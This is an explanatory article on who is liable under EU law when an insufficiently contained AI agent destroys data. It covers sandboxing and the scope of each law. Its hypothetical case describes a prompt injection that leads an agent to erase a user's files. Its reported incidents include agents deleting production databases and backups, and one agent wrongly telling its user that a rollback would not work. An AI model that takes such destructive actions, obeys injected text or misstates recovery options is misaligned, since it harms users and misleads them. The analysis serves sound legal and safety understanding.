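# Who is liable in the EU when a poorly contained AI agent causes damage

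## AI agents, containment and the EU laws involved

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account. Agents sometimes wrongly delete files, send money or change account settings. Two European Union (EU) laws of October 2024 bear most directly on who pays for the damage. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to compensate individuals for certain damage caused by defective products, including software. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which regulates AI systems according to risk, and national rules on contract and negligence also apply. The EU has no liability law specific to AI. The Commission withdrew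 its proposed AI Liability Directive, though *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported renewed calls for one after recent incidents with agents.

### What an agent can do that a chatbot cannot

A chatbot only returns text, so a destructive command in its answer has no effect until a person runs it. An agent can run the command itself. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, treat this use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. They add that an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, carries out intermediate steps without asking about each one, changes things outside itself (files, emails, databases, transactions) and revises its plan when it sees the results. The coding agents in their survey have access to a terminal and cloud infrastructure, and they write code, test it, commit it to a repository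 and deploy it to a staging server.

An AI agent runs in a fairly simple loop. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details of the action, such as a command to delete a folder. The program executes the command, passes the output back to the model and asks for the next step, until the model reports that it has finished. Whatever the tools read enters the same stream of text as the user's request, and models cannot reliably tell the two apart. This makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

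Neither the directive nor the AI Act has a separate legal category for agents. Nannini and colleagues think the AI Act omits one deliberately, because it regulates systems by what they do rather than how engineers build them. On their reading, an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1).

### Forms of containment

Other software can block an agent's command after the model issues it and before it runs. Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach or change, regardless of the model's output. A vendor can write "never delete photos" into the agent's standing instructions, and the model will usually comply, but a mistake or a prompt injection can override that instruction. A file permission that the operating system enforces would still block the deletion. Nannini and colleagues likewise call for "privilege minimization outside the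 generative model".

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts an agent's access to files, networks and accounts. The operating system or a virtual machine can hide all files outside one folder from the agent, or make them read-only, so any attempt to delete them fails. A stricter design gives the agent a copy to work on and leaves the originals unchanged until the user accepts the changes. Network isolation blocks every connection except those on an approved list, so an agent that has read private files has few places to send them. The agent also encounters fewer unfamiliar web pages.

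Isolating an agent on the laptop does little to protect data stored elsewhere. An agent with the password to a cloud storage account can delete everything in it from inside a tight sandbox, because the deletion happens on the storage company's servers. Narrow credentials address this by replacing the full password with a key that opens one folder, permits only reading, or expires after an hour.

Many agents also use approval prompts, which pause the program and ask the user to confirm an action. Nannini and colleagues describe a range from confirmation of every action to fully autonomous execution of many steps. Prompts are a weaker substitute for containment because they depend on the user's judgment. A long task can produce dozens of requests, nearly all harmless, and people get used to clicking "yes". Users who do not program may not understand the command they are approving. Once they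 approve it, the prompt does nothing to limit the damage. The click also leaves a record that the user agreed, which a company may later want to use against the user.

Containment limits the work an agent can do, since it cannot work in a folder it cannot open. This gives vendors a commercial reason to leave the sandbox off or make it optional. Some vendors use default sandboxing, which means the sandbox is on unless the user turns it off, and others do not.

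### The companies behind an agent

Several businesses usually contribute to one agent. A model provider trains the AI model and sells access to it. A tooling vendor supplies the agent, a framework for building agents, or a connector between agents and other software. An integrator builds another company's agent, model or connector into its own product or service. The user is the person or business that runs the agent, and the AI Act calls a professional user a deployer. One company can hold more than one of these roles, for example when a model provider sells an agent that runs on its own model. Nannini and colleagues point out that when different companies provide the model and the agent, the AI Act regulates the two separately and places separate duties on each company.

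The Product Liability Directive centres on the manufacturer, which under Article 4(10) includes anyone who develops a product and anyone who puts their name on it to present themselves as its maker. Under Recital 13, AI system providers, as the AI Act defines them, should also count as manufacturers. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but only the articles are binding. Someone who merely runs an agent will mostly not count as a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. In Januschewsky's view, the adviser does not become a manufacturer but is still liable for mistakes in the letters under the older rules. This is an inference, but it fits the text of Article 4 well.

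### Safety rules and liability rules

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act are mainly safety rules. They set requirements for how companies build and maintain products. Public authorities enforce them by ordering corrections, taking products off the market or imposing fines, and can act before anyone has suffered harm. However, fines go into public funds and do not compensate the person whose files were lost.

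Liability rules apply after damage has occurred, when an injured person claims compensation from whoever the law holds responsible, in court if necessary. Nobody routinely enforces these rules on that person's behalf, so their effect on companies depends on how many people can and do sue. Safety rules can also affect a liability claim, because Article 7(2)(f) of the directive requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to take relevant safety requirements into account, including those on cybersecurity.

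Liability takes two forms. Under fault liability, the injured person must show that someone failed to take the care the law demands. No-fault liability, also called strict liability, requires compensation without proof of carelessness. The directive uses no-fault liability. Article 10(1) requires the claimant to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, so a vendor can lose a case even if it tested its agent for a year.

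Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm done by an agent only if the product is defective. Article 7(1) defines a defect as a lack of the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent can make a mistake that causes damage without being defective in that sense. Much of the legal uncertainty about poorly contained agents is about whether poor containment counts as a defect, because the directive doesn't mention sandboxes.

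Fault-based liability still applies alongside the new regime. Article 2(4)(b) preserves an injured person's national rights in contract, and other claims based on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. The consultancy IBF Solutions notes that Germany has both fault-based liability under section 823(1) of the Civil Code and no-fault product liability. An injured person can also bring fault-based claims against non-manufacturers, such as a business that ran an agent carelessly.

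### When the laws apply

The Cyber Resilience Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, without national legislation. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. The Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. Member states still pass supporting legislation, and the interior committee approved the German bill in October, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026).

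A directive sets a result that each EU member state must then write into national law, a step known as transposition. Article 22 of the EU directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to do this. The new rules cover products placed on the market, or first put into service, after 8 December 2026. A product is placed on the market when it is first supplied on the EU market in the course of business, whether paid or free.

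As first published, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Article 21 keeps the previous directive, 85/374/EEC of 1985, in force for products placed on the market before that date, so a product placed on the market on 9 December itself would have come under neither directive. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the wording to include 9 December.

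Which regime applies depends on when the product was launched, not when the damage occurs. If a vendor first sold an agent in November 2026 and that agent deletes someone's files in 2028, the 1985 directive governs the claim, unless a later software change has made the agent legally a new product. Which directive applies can decide the outcome of a claim. According to Recital 3 of the new directive, the old one had led to legal uncertainty, particularly over what counts as a "product".

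Germany has transposed the Product Liability Directive on time. The government's bill, as printed by the Bundestag, rewrites the whole Product Liability Act of 1989 because so much of it had to change. Januschewsky reports that parliament passed the new act on 8 October 2026 and that it appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), the act applies from 9 December and expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems.

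Austria has not yet replaced its 1988 product liability act. The justice ministry's draft of a full replacement reached parliament on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but by 4 December Januschewsky could find no government bill, which is the next step. The draft names 9 December as its starting date, which Austria now looks very likely to miss.

Late transposition hurts claimants because a person cannot normally rely on an untransposed directive against a company. Article 24 addresses the directive to the member states, not to companies, and the Court of Justice of the EU has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on private parties. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), Italy had failed to transpose a directive that let consumers cancel contracts made away from business premises, and the Court held that a consumer could not rely on the directive against the company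 that had sold her a language course. She was left with two weaker routes. National courts must interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as they can, and a state may have to compensate people for losses caused by its delay.

If no new act is in force, an Austrian who sues over a product launched in January 2027 would have to rely on the 1988 act. Januschewsky recalls that people disputed whether software was a product under the old law. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a state that misses a deadline, and often does. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) describes a batch of formal letters sent in September over other directives, with two months to reply. Such proceedings put pressure on governments but do not compensate injured people. Even without a new act, Januschewsky advises software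 makers to behave as if the new law already applied, because the directive leaves Austria little room to depart from it. Article 3 supports this reasoning, since it bars states from adopting stricter or looser rules unless the directive allows them.

### Marta's laptop

Marta, an invented claimant, is a freelance photographer in Germany who uses one laptop for work and family life. Her case is set in 2028, when both laws apply in full.

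Early that year, a vendor based outside the EU launches a desktop agent on the EU market. The agent runs on the customer's computer and sends its requests over the internet to another company's model. It works with storage services through a free, open-source connector that a volunteer maintains. The vendor ships the agent with its sandbox switched off, so the agent can do anything on the computer that the customer can.

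An integrator in the EU bundles this agent with its own storage software. It also widens the agent's file access by giving it credentials to change and delete files on every drive the customer can open, including shared drives. Marta buys the bundle and asks the agent to tidy her laptop. The agent permanently deletes her family photos, the files from several client jobs and her sister's private files on a drive they share. Marta has no backup. Her sister has never used the agent and has no contract with any of the companies.

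In version A, the agent mistakes folders with similar names for duplicates and erases the wrong ones. In version B, it searches the web for advice on freeing disk space and opens a page that contains a prompt injection, hidden text instructing AI agents to erase the user's files. The agent obeys. Nobody can find out who wrote the page.

Narrow credentials would have protected the sister's files in both versions, since tidying a laptop does not require access to a shared drive. A list of approved websites might have kept the agent away from the page in version B, but would have made no difference in version A. The family photos and client files are harder to protect, because Marta asked the agent to clean up the disk that held them, which it could not do without being able to delete files. Only a sandbox that worked on a copy, or kept deleted files recoverable for a while, would have saved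 them. Marta would probably have approved a prompt asking whether to remove 4,000 duplicate files.

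## Which agent software the two laws cover

Both laws cover the agent that Marta installed on her laptop. If the vendor had instead run it on its own servers and let her use it through a web page, the Product Liability Directive would still have applied, but the Cyber Resilience Act generally would not have. The directive covers software however the supplier delivers it, while the Act mostly covers software that runs on the user's side.

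### Software as a product under the directive

Article 4(1) of the European Union directive defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. The articles do not define software, but the examples in Recital 13 include computer programs, applications and AI systems. Under the recital, a program counts whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service, so a vendor cannot avoid the directive by moving its agent to a server.

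The directive does not cover services as such (Recital 17), but it treats some online services as parts of a product. Article 4(3) defines a "related service" as a digital service that a product needs to perform one or more of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. A related service counts as a component if the manufacturer supplies it or consents to another company supplying it. The model that Marta's agent calls over the internet fits this description, since the agent cannot plan its steps without it. Recital 17 excludes internet access, so her internet connection does not count.

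Information is not a product either. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and the Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Recital 13 treats the content of digital files, such as e-books, the same way. The recital covers software because software can cause damage "through its execution". An agent that deletes photos clearly fits that description, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that gives wrong advice does.

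Recital 13 also excludes "the mere source code of software", meaning the program text that developers write. The exclusion is awkward for agents because computers run many of them directly from that text, without first converting it into a separate program file. A footnote in the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) interprets the exclusion broadly, treating computer code itself as outside the directive, so a company selling code could be liable only under national law.

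Taken literally, the footnote would exempt an agent merely because its maker shipped it as readable scripts. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that the method of delivery does not matter. A narrower reading would exclude code only as text, such as a listing that a developer buys to adapt, and would cover the program once it runs. This reading seems better, but no court has ruled on it yet.

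### Where the software runs, under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to "products with digital elements". Article 3(1) defines these as software or hardware products and their "remote data processing solutions", including components that a company places on the market separately. Article 2(1) limits the Act to products whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. An agent that sends requests to a model over the internet meets this condition.

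The definition does not state whether a program on the supplier's servers is a product, but the Commission's final guidance of July 2026 addresses this. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance covers software that a user obtains and runs on a system on the user's side. The guidance, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, excludes software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user", unless it is covered for another reason. A phone app or browser extension that someone installs is therefore a product. A web application that people use only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of a product.

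Only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and the formal status of the guidance is slightly unclear. Orrick says the guidance was adopted on 27 July. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, says that only the content was approved then and that formal adoption will follow once all language versions exist. National authorities will probably follow the guidance either way.

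Where the software runs is a poor indicator of how much damage an agent can do, since an agent with the user's passwords can delete online data from anywhere. The EU regulates the security of cloud services through other laws, such as NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations and digital services. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that moving a feature from the customer's computer to the cloud may reduce a company's exposure to the Act but bring it under NIS2.

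Some cloud software still falls under the Act as part of a product. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) sets out the final guidance's test for remote data processing, which has three conditions:

- The processing takes place at a distance.
- The product could not perform one of its functions without it.
- The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or someone else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

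Renting servers from another company makes no difference, because the test depends on who developed the software, not on who owns the machines.

Under the third condition, whether the Act treats a model as part of an agent probably depends on who developed or commissioned the model. If a model provider sells a desktop agent that runs on its own model, the model's servers probably fall under the Act as part of the agent. Marta's vendor buys access to another company's model, which the vendor neither developed nor commissioned, so that model is probably outside the product under the Act. The vendor must still assess the risks of depending on it. Under the directive, the same model is probably a component, because a related service needs only the manufacturer's consent.

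It is less clear whether the Act covers optional cloud features. DLA Piper, writing before the final guidance, suggested that they may fall outside the Act if the installed software is complete without them. However, Article 3(2) refers to "one of its functions", and Schutzwerk notes that the guidance does not limit this to core functions. If a coding agent works offline but offers cloud backup through the vendor's own software, the Act probably covers the backup service.

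Commentators also disagree on whether update servers count as remote data processing. Schutzwerk includes a manufacturer's own update service, whereas Orrick reports that the guidance excludes systems for distributing security updates.

### First supply and first use

Under both laws, a product is placed on the market when it is first supplied commercially in the EU, even if it is free. An agent that a company offers for free to attract paying customers can therefore count as placed on the market.

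A "beta" label does little to change this. Article 4(3) of the Act lets companies release unfinished software that does not comply, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible warning saying so. An agent that has stayed in "preview" for two years while customers use it for real work would probably not qualify. The directive has no exception for test versions.

The Commission's March draft treats a software manufacturer as placing every copy on the market at once, when it first offers the finished version. Physical goods are placed on the market item by item, even if they are identical, but any number of people can download the same file. If a company first offers version 1.0.0 on 1 January 2028 and a customer buys it on 15 January, the customer's copy counts as placed on the market on 1 January. Orrick reports that the final guidance has the same rule and also treats variants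 with different components, configurations or enabled functions as distinct products. Editions of an agent with and without a sandbox might therefore be two products.

The single date is less certain to apply under the new directive. The two definitions are worded almost identically, but the March draft is expressly limited to the Cyber Resilience Act. If a vendor first offers an agent in November 2026 and a customer downloads the unchanged version in January 2027, the 1985 directive governs a claim under the Commission's approach, while an item-by-item approach would bring that copy under the new directive. A single date makes more sense for a cloud agent, since its customers never receive a copy.

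The directive also covers products that nobody sells. Article 4(9) defines "putting into service" as the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before. Recital 26 gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples, but the article applies to any product. Article 4(10)(c) treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer.

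If a photo-printing company builds an agent to manage its customers' online albums and the agent deletes a family's pictures, the family could sue the company as the agent's manufacturer, even though the company never offered the agent to anyone. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, applies only to products made available on the market, and Article 3(13) defines a manufacturer as someone who markets a product under their own name or trademark. Neither law covers a hobbyist who builds an agent for use at home.

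### A cloud agent with weekly updates

Vendors can change cloud agents every week without customers installing anything. Most updates do not create a new product, because under Recital 40 of the directive only a substantial modification does. After such a modification, the new product counts as made available or put into service when the change is made. Other updates leave the original date unchanged, but the vendor can still be liable for a defect they introduce.

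Article 4(18) takes the threshold for a substantial modification from product safety law where such a threshold exists. If there is none, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Recital 39 describes a looser test in which any one of several changes is enough, but the article is binding and the recital is not.

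A cloud agent might only be able to read and summarise email at launch. It remains the same product while the vendor fixes bugs and improves the summaries. If the vendor then lets it delete messages and pay bills, the agent has a new purpose and can cause new kinds of losses, so the update probably creates a new product unless the vendor foresaw the change in its first risk assessment. The new product has a new ten-year period for claims under Article 17(1)(b). If the vendor launched the original agent before 9 December 2026, the update also moves the agent from the 1985 directive to the new one.

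A vendor may also replace the underlying model while leaving the agent's tools and permissions alone, which is harder to classify. The new model may perform much better and still make different mistakes, and a court would need evidence that the risk had increased. Recital 40 mentions modifications that result from an AI system's continuous learning, so a change can count as a modification even if nobody released an update.

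For a downloaded agent, the threshold for a substantial change probably comes from the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Article 3(30), a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's main security requirements or alters the intended purpose the manufacturer assessed. A downloaded agent may therefore become a new product more easily than a cloud agent that no safety law covers, although neither law states this.

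Several examples in the Commission's March draft resemble changes to agents. In one, a manufacturer sells a dashboard that only displays data from machines and later lets it control them, which is a substantial modification. In another, the control features are present but switched off at launch. Switching them on is not a substantial modification because the original risk assessment covers both their activation and the safeguards. A vendor can avoid creating a new product by assessing the risks of an agent's future powers before launch.

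An update's size matters little in deciding whether it is a substantial modification. A "remember me" option that stores login tokens on the device can be substantial if the manufacturer had not considered that someone might steal them. New interfaces that outsiders can reach may also qualify, according to Addleshaw Goddard. An update that switches on an old agent's existing sandbox would usually not make the agent a new product, because the draft treats tightening existing security settings as a way of reducing risk.

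Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are subject to the Act's reporting duties, which began in September. The Act's other requirements apply to them only if they are later substantially modified. Even then, the manufacturer has to bring only the modified part into compliance, according to the industry group Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*.

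### Free and open-source software

Article 2(2) of the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar effect because, under its definitions, non-commercial software does not count as made available on the market. Article 3(48) of the Act defines free and open-source software as software with openly shared source code and a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely. Software does not meet this definition if the company behind it shows the code only to paying customers.

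Under Recital 14 of the directive, a supplier acts commercially if it charges for the software, or if it requires personal data and uses them for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The Act's recitals add other signs of commercial activity, such as using free software as a platform for selling other services. Orrick reports that a donation link does not show an intention to profit, even if donations exceed costs. The exception it reports is when people in practice have to donate to get the software or some of its functions.

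Many companies offer free and paid editions of the same program. The Commission treats these as separate products, even if the code is almost identical. The company is the manufacturer of the paid edition, and the free edition is not on the market unless the company monetises it in some other way.

The two laws treat non-profit organisations differently. The March draft gives the example of a free browser that earns money from search engines but is not on the market for the purposes of the Act, because it belongs to an organisation that spends all its surplus on non-profit aims. Recital 14 of the directive also presumes that supply by non-profits is not commercial, unless it occurs in the course of a commercial activity. A non-profit that charges for an agent could therefore be liable under the directive without having a manufacturer's duties under the Act.

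An organisation that is not the software's manufacturer may still have duties as an "open-source software steward", which Article 3(14) of the Act defines as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports the development of open-source software intended for commercial activities and ensures its viability. A foundation that maintains an agent framework is a typical case. A company can also be the steward of a connector library it gives away and the manufacturer of a paid agent that uses the library. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, and these depend on whether they provide developers, servers or only administrative help. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the guidance does not exempt organisations that give only incidental support.

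The directive has no steward category, so being a steward does not in itself create no-fault liability. An individual volunteer cannot be a steward, because Article 3(14) covers only legal persons. The volunteer who maintains the connector in Marta's case is therefore outside both laws, provided the project is not commercial.

A company that builds free code into a paid product cannot use the volunteer's exemption. Under Recital 15 of the directive, an injured person can hold that company liable for damage caused by a defect in the free component, but not the component's developer. If a fault in the connector had caused the deletion of Marta's files, she would have a claim against the company that integrated it, provided the other conditions for liability were met. Article 13(5) of the Act also requires the manufacturer to exercise due diligence when it integrates the component, but the Act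 does not make the manufacturer responsible for the component's separate compliance.

### Results for common kinds of agent software

Unless otherwise stated, the table assumes that a company supplies the software in the EU. "Contestable" marks results that a court could reasonably decide either way.

| Software | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded coding agent | Covered | Covered |
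| Agent used only through a web page | Covered | Generally not covered |
| Free open-source framework from a company that sells hosting | Contestable | Contestable |
| Paid hosting for that framework | Covered if the customer gets hosted software | Contestable: covered if it supports a product's functions |
| Downloadable model weights | Contestable | Contestable |
| Paid connector that the customer installs | Covered | Covered |
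| Free open-source connector from a volunteer | Not covered | Not covered |
| Text file of agent instructions | Probably not covered; contestable | Probably not covered; contestable |
| Agent built in-house for business use | Covered; contestable if the business only configured it | Not covered |

A browser extension can change the result for a browser-based agent. If the vendor supplies an extension that lets the agent click buttons on other websites, the extension is a product under the Act. The vendor's servers then probably become part of that product, because the extension cannot work without them.

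Two examples in the March draft support different answers for a framework with paid hosting. A free open-source VPN app, which routes a user's internet traffic through other servers, is on the market because users can pay for additional servers through the app. A free command-line tool is not on the market merely because its publisher separately sells training and installation help. A framework resembles the VPN app if it prompts developers to deploy their agents on the company's paid servers, but is closer to the command-line tool if it works fully on any computer and the company sells hosting separately. The directive's recitals are less detailed, so a court would have even more room to decide.

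It is unclear whether model weights, the numbers that a model acquires during training, count as software under either law. The weights determine most of what the resulting system does. However, a file of weights does nothing until a separate program loads it, and Article 3(4) of the Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code. The directive names AI systems as software, but Recital 97 of the AI Act states that a model is not an AI system on its own. A developer may also have difficulty claiming the open-source exemption. Some licences for downloadable models restrict certain uses, which conflicts with the freedoms that Article 3(48) of the Cyber Resilience Act requires, and a developer may publish the weights without the code and data behind them. These doubts matter less once a company builds the weights into a paid agent, because the weights then become a component of its product.

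Some agents read text files of standing instructions, which people also share online. Such a file might tell an agent to delete every file with "copy" in its name. The file looks like information, and Recital 16 supports excluding it because digital files as such are not products, and the directive makes a special exception for files that control machines such as 3D printers. The opposing argument is that an agent can carry out the instructions without anyone reading them, so the text works much like a program. Exclusion fits the directive's wording better, but the same reasoning does not extend to a file that contains scripts. A vendor that ships instructions with its agent supplies them as a component, because Article 4(4) includes intangible items.

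When a business sets up an in-house agent, it can be unclear whether it has developed a product. A business that writes its own program around a purchased model clearly has. One that types a few instructions into a finished agent is more like Januschewsky's tax adviser, who only uses ChatGPT. Many businesses fall between these cases because they choose the tools, write the instructions and supply the passwords in a ready-made agent builder, but write no code. Article 4(10)(c) gives no test for them, even though their choice of tools and passwords may largely determine what the agent can destroy.

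## Which losses product liability compensates

The EU's Product Liability Directive compensates only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data (Article 6(1)). A court can therefore find an agent defective and still award nothing under the directive. The limits on compensation for data matter most for agents, because deleted files are the damage the press reports most often.

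### Who can claim

Article 5(1) gives natural persons, meaning human beings, the right to compensation. A company cannot claim for its own losses, even if it has one owner and no staff. A self-employed person can claim, but only for the losses listed in Article 6. The injured person does not need to have bought or used the product, so a bystander can claim on the same terms as a customer.

A company can sometimes sue over an individual's loss. Under Article 5(2)(a), an insurer that has paid for a customer's ruined floor can take over the customer's claim against the manufacturer. Recital 27 leaves it to national law whether claims can also come from people who suffer as a result of someone else's damage, such as the relatives of a person who dies.

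### Injury, property and data

Personal injury includes psychological harm if it is medically recognised. Recital 21 refers to certified damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. A week of distress over deleted photos would not meet that standard. Diagnosed depression might, but the claimant would have to prove that the deletion caused it.

The directive covers damage to any property, with three exceptions. The first is the defective product itself, so a buyer who wants a refund for a useless agent has to claim under contract law. The second is a product damaged by a component that the product's manufacturer built in or allowed. If a laptop maker preinstalls an agent that ruins the laptop, the owner probably cannot claim for the laptop, but she could if she had installed another company's agent herself without the laptop maker's involvement. The third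 is property used exclusively for professional purposes.

For data, "corruption" is as important as "destruction". A photo overwritten with zeros still appears in its folder, but its owner has lost it as much as if it had been deleted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that 44% of the harmful operations were writes, such as replacing a file's contents with placeholder text, and 39% were deletions.

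When one of these types of damage occurs, Article 6(2) covers all resulting material losses, such as medical bills or lost income. It covers non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, only as far as national law allows. Member states also set the rules for calculating compensation.

Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or damage to property or data. An agent that pays the wrong person causes this kind of loss. Privacy breaches and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves either, and Recital 20 distinguishes data leaks from the destruction of data. People who lose money or privacy in these ways, and companies that lose business, have to claim under other laws.

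### Property and data used partly for work

The directive covers property used for both work and private life, but not data used for both. Property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work, so a freelancer who also watches films on her work laptop can claim for damage to it. The reason given in Recital 25 is that people increasingly use property for both purposes. Data are excluded if they are used for work at all, "even if not exclusively so" (Recital 22), so the directive does not cover a household budget in which the freelancer also records business expenses.

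The Commission's 2022 proposal applied the same rule to property and data, so it covered data "not used exclusively for professional purposes" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*). The final text covers less data, to avoid a risk of litigation in too many cases (Recital 22).

This difference can decide whether a freelancer recovers lost income. If a defective agent physically ruins her laptop and she cannot work for a week, Article 6(2) appears to cover the lost income because it results from damage to covered property. If the agent instead deletes her client files but leaves the laptop working, she cannot recover that week's income because the loss results from damage to professional data.

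Whether product liability covers the deletion of an operating system is less clear. The owner could argue that a laptop that will not start is damaged property. The manufacturer could reply that the agent only deleted data, and Recital 20 gives "digital files deleted from a hard drive" as its example of data loss. If every deletion also counted as damage to the drive, the limit on professional data would have little effect. A court might therefore allow a claim for getting the laptop working again but not for the work files on it.

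The directive also does not specify how much data a court should assess as one unit. Treating a whole drive as one unit would defeat almost every claim by someone who works from home. Assessing each file separately fits the wording at least as well, since a holiday photo not used for work does not become professional data because it is stored beside an invoice.

### Free backups and small claims

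Under Recital 20 of the directive, losing data does not automatically cause a material loss if the victim can get the data back at no cost, for example from a backup or by downloading them again, or if a company in the supply chain restores them. A user with a free backup may therefore have no claim against the maker of an agent that erased the data. If recovery costs money, the directive covers that cost.

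Article 6 of the new directive also drops the 1985 directive's €500 threshold for property damage. Germany applied that threshold as a deduction, so an owner there with €800 of damage could recover only €300. The change matters for deleted files because the provable loss may be no more than a technician's bill. However, a right to recover €200 is of limited use if a lawsuit costs more.

### Marta's files and her sister's

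The types of damage are the same whether the agent misread the folder names (version A) or followed a prompt injection (version B). The table adds two files that a photographer could easily have on her laptop and assumes that Marta and her sister can prove the other conditions for liability.

| Item | Within Article 6? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's family photos | Yes | She used them only privately |
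| Files from client jobs | No | Professional data |
| A family portrait that Marta also shows to clients | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| A catalogue indexing both family and client photos | Probably not | One file serves both purposes |
| The laptop | Yes, if damaged | She does not use it exclusively for work |
| Her sister's private files on the shared drive | Yes | The sister is a natural person and needs no contract |

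Marta's laptop still works, so she has no property damage to claim for. She also cannot claim the fees she lost on the client jobs. Her sister's files remain private data even if Marta keeps work files on the same drive, because Article 6(1)(c) concerns how the data are used and does not mention where they are stored.

The directive covers the family photos, but Marta may get little compensation for them because they have almost no market value and nobody can take them again. She could claim the reasonable cost of a data recovery service. If the service charges €900 to search a disk that held both family and client files, a court would have to decide how much of the bill relates to the family photos, and the directive has no rule for splitting it.

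The sentimental value is a non-material loss, so compensation for it depends on national law. Section 253 of the German Civil Code generally allows money for non-material loss only if a statute provides for it, mainly for injuries to a person. Marta would probably get nothing for the sentimental value in Germany. French courts have been more generous, so she could get more there. In the *Lunus* case of 1962, the Court of Cassation accepted compensation for an owner's distress at the death of a racehorse.

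Her sister is in the same position, except that if the company that stores the shared drive restores an older copy of her files for free, she will probably have no material loss left to claim.

### Reported cases of agents deleting data

Companies put the agents in the following incidents on the market before 9 December 2026, so the new directive would not apply to any resulting claims. Some of the losses also occurred in the United States. The incidents can still illustrate which losses Article 6 covers if we assume that the directive applied and that each agent was defective.

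In the best-known case, from July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using to test the agent, according to Fortune (2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Article 6 would not have covered this loss, because the data were used for professional purposes.

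In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code destroyed the database of an online course platform run by the engineer Alexey Grigorev. He explained in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata, that the agent had also deleted the automated backups. Amazon's cloud division restored the database after about 24 hours from a copy he could not see. Grigorev had upgraded his support contract to get faster help, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. That increase would be a recovery cost under Recital 20 if the data were private, but the data belonged to his course platform.

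The platform also held students' homework, which is harder to classify. A student might have used it only privately while the platform used it professionally, and Article 6(1)(c) does not specify whose use counts. After the restoration, most students would have had no material loss anyway.

PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported that the coding agent Cursor deleted it in about nine seconds and that the disruption lasted 30 hours. The hosting company Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither PocketOS nor the rental companies could have claimed compensation under EU product liability law. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*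 reported in October 2026 that an agent had wiped a finished season from a production server. The show's producers could not have claimed either.

An individual can lose professional data too. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude had deleted William Baude's current syllabus and a year of his lecture notes at the University of Chicago. He recovered the files through Dropbox. Baude is a natural person, but he used the files for his job, so he would have had no claim even if he had not recovered them.

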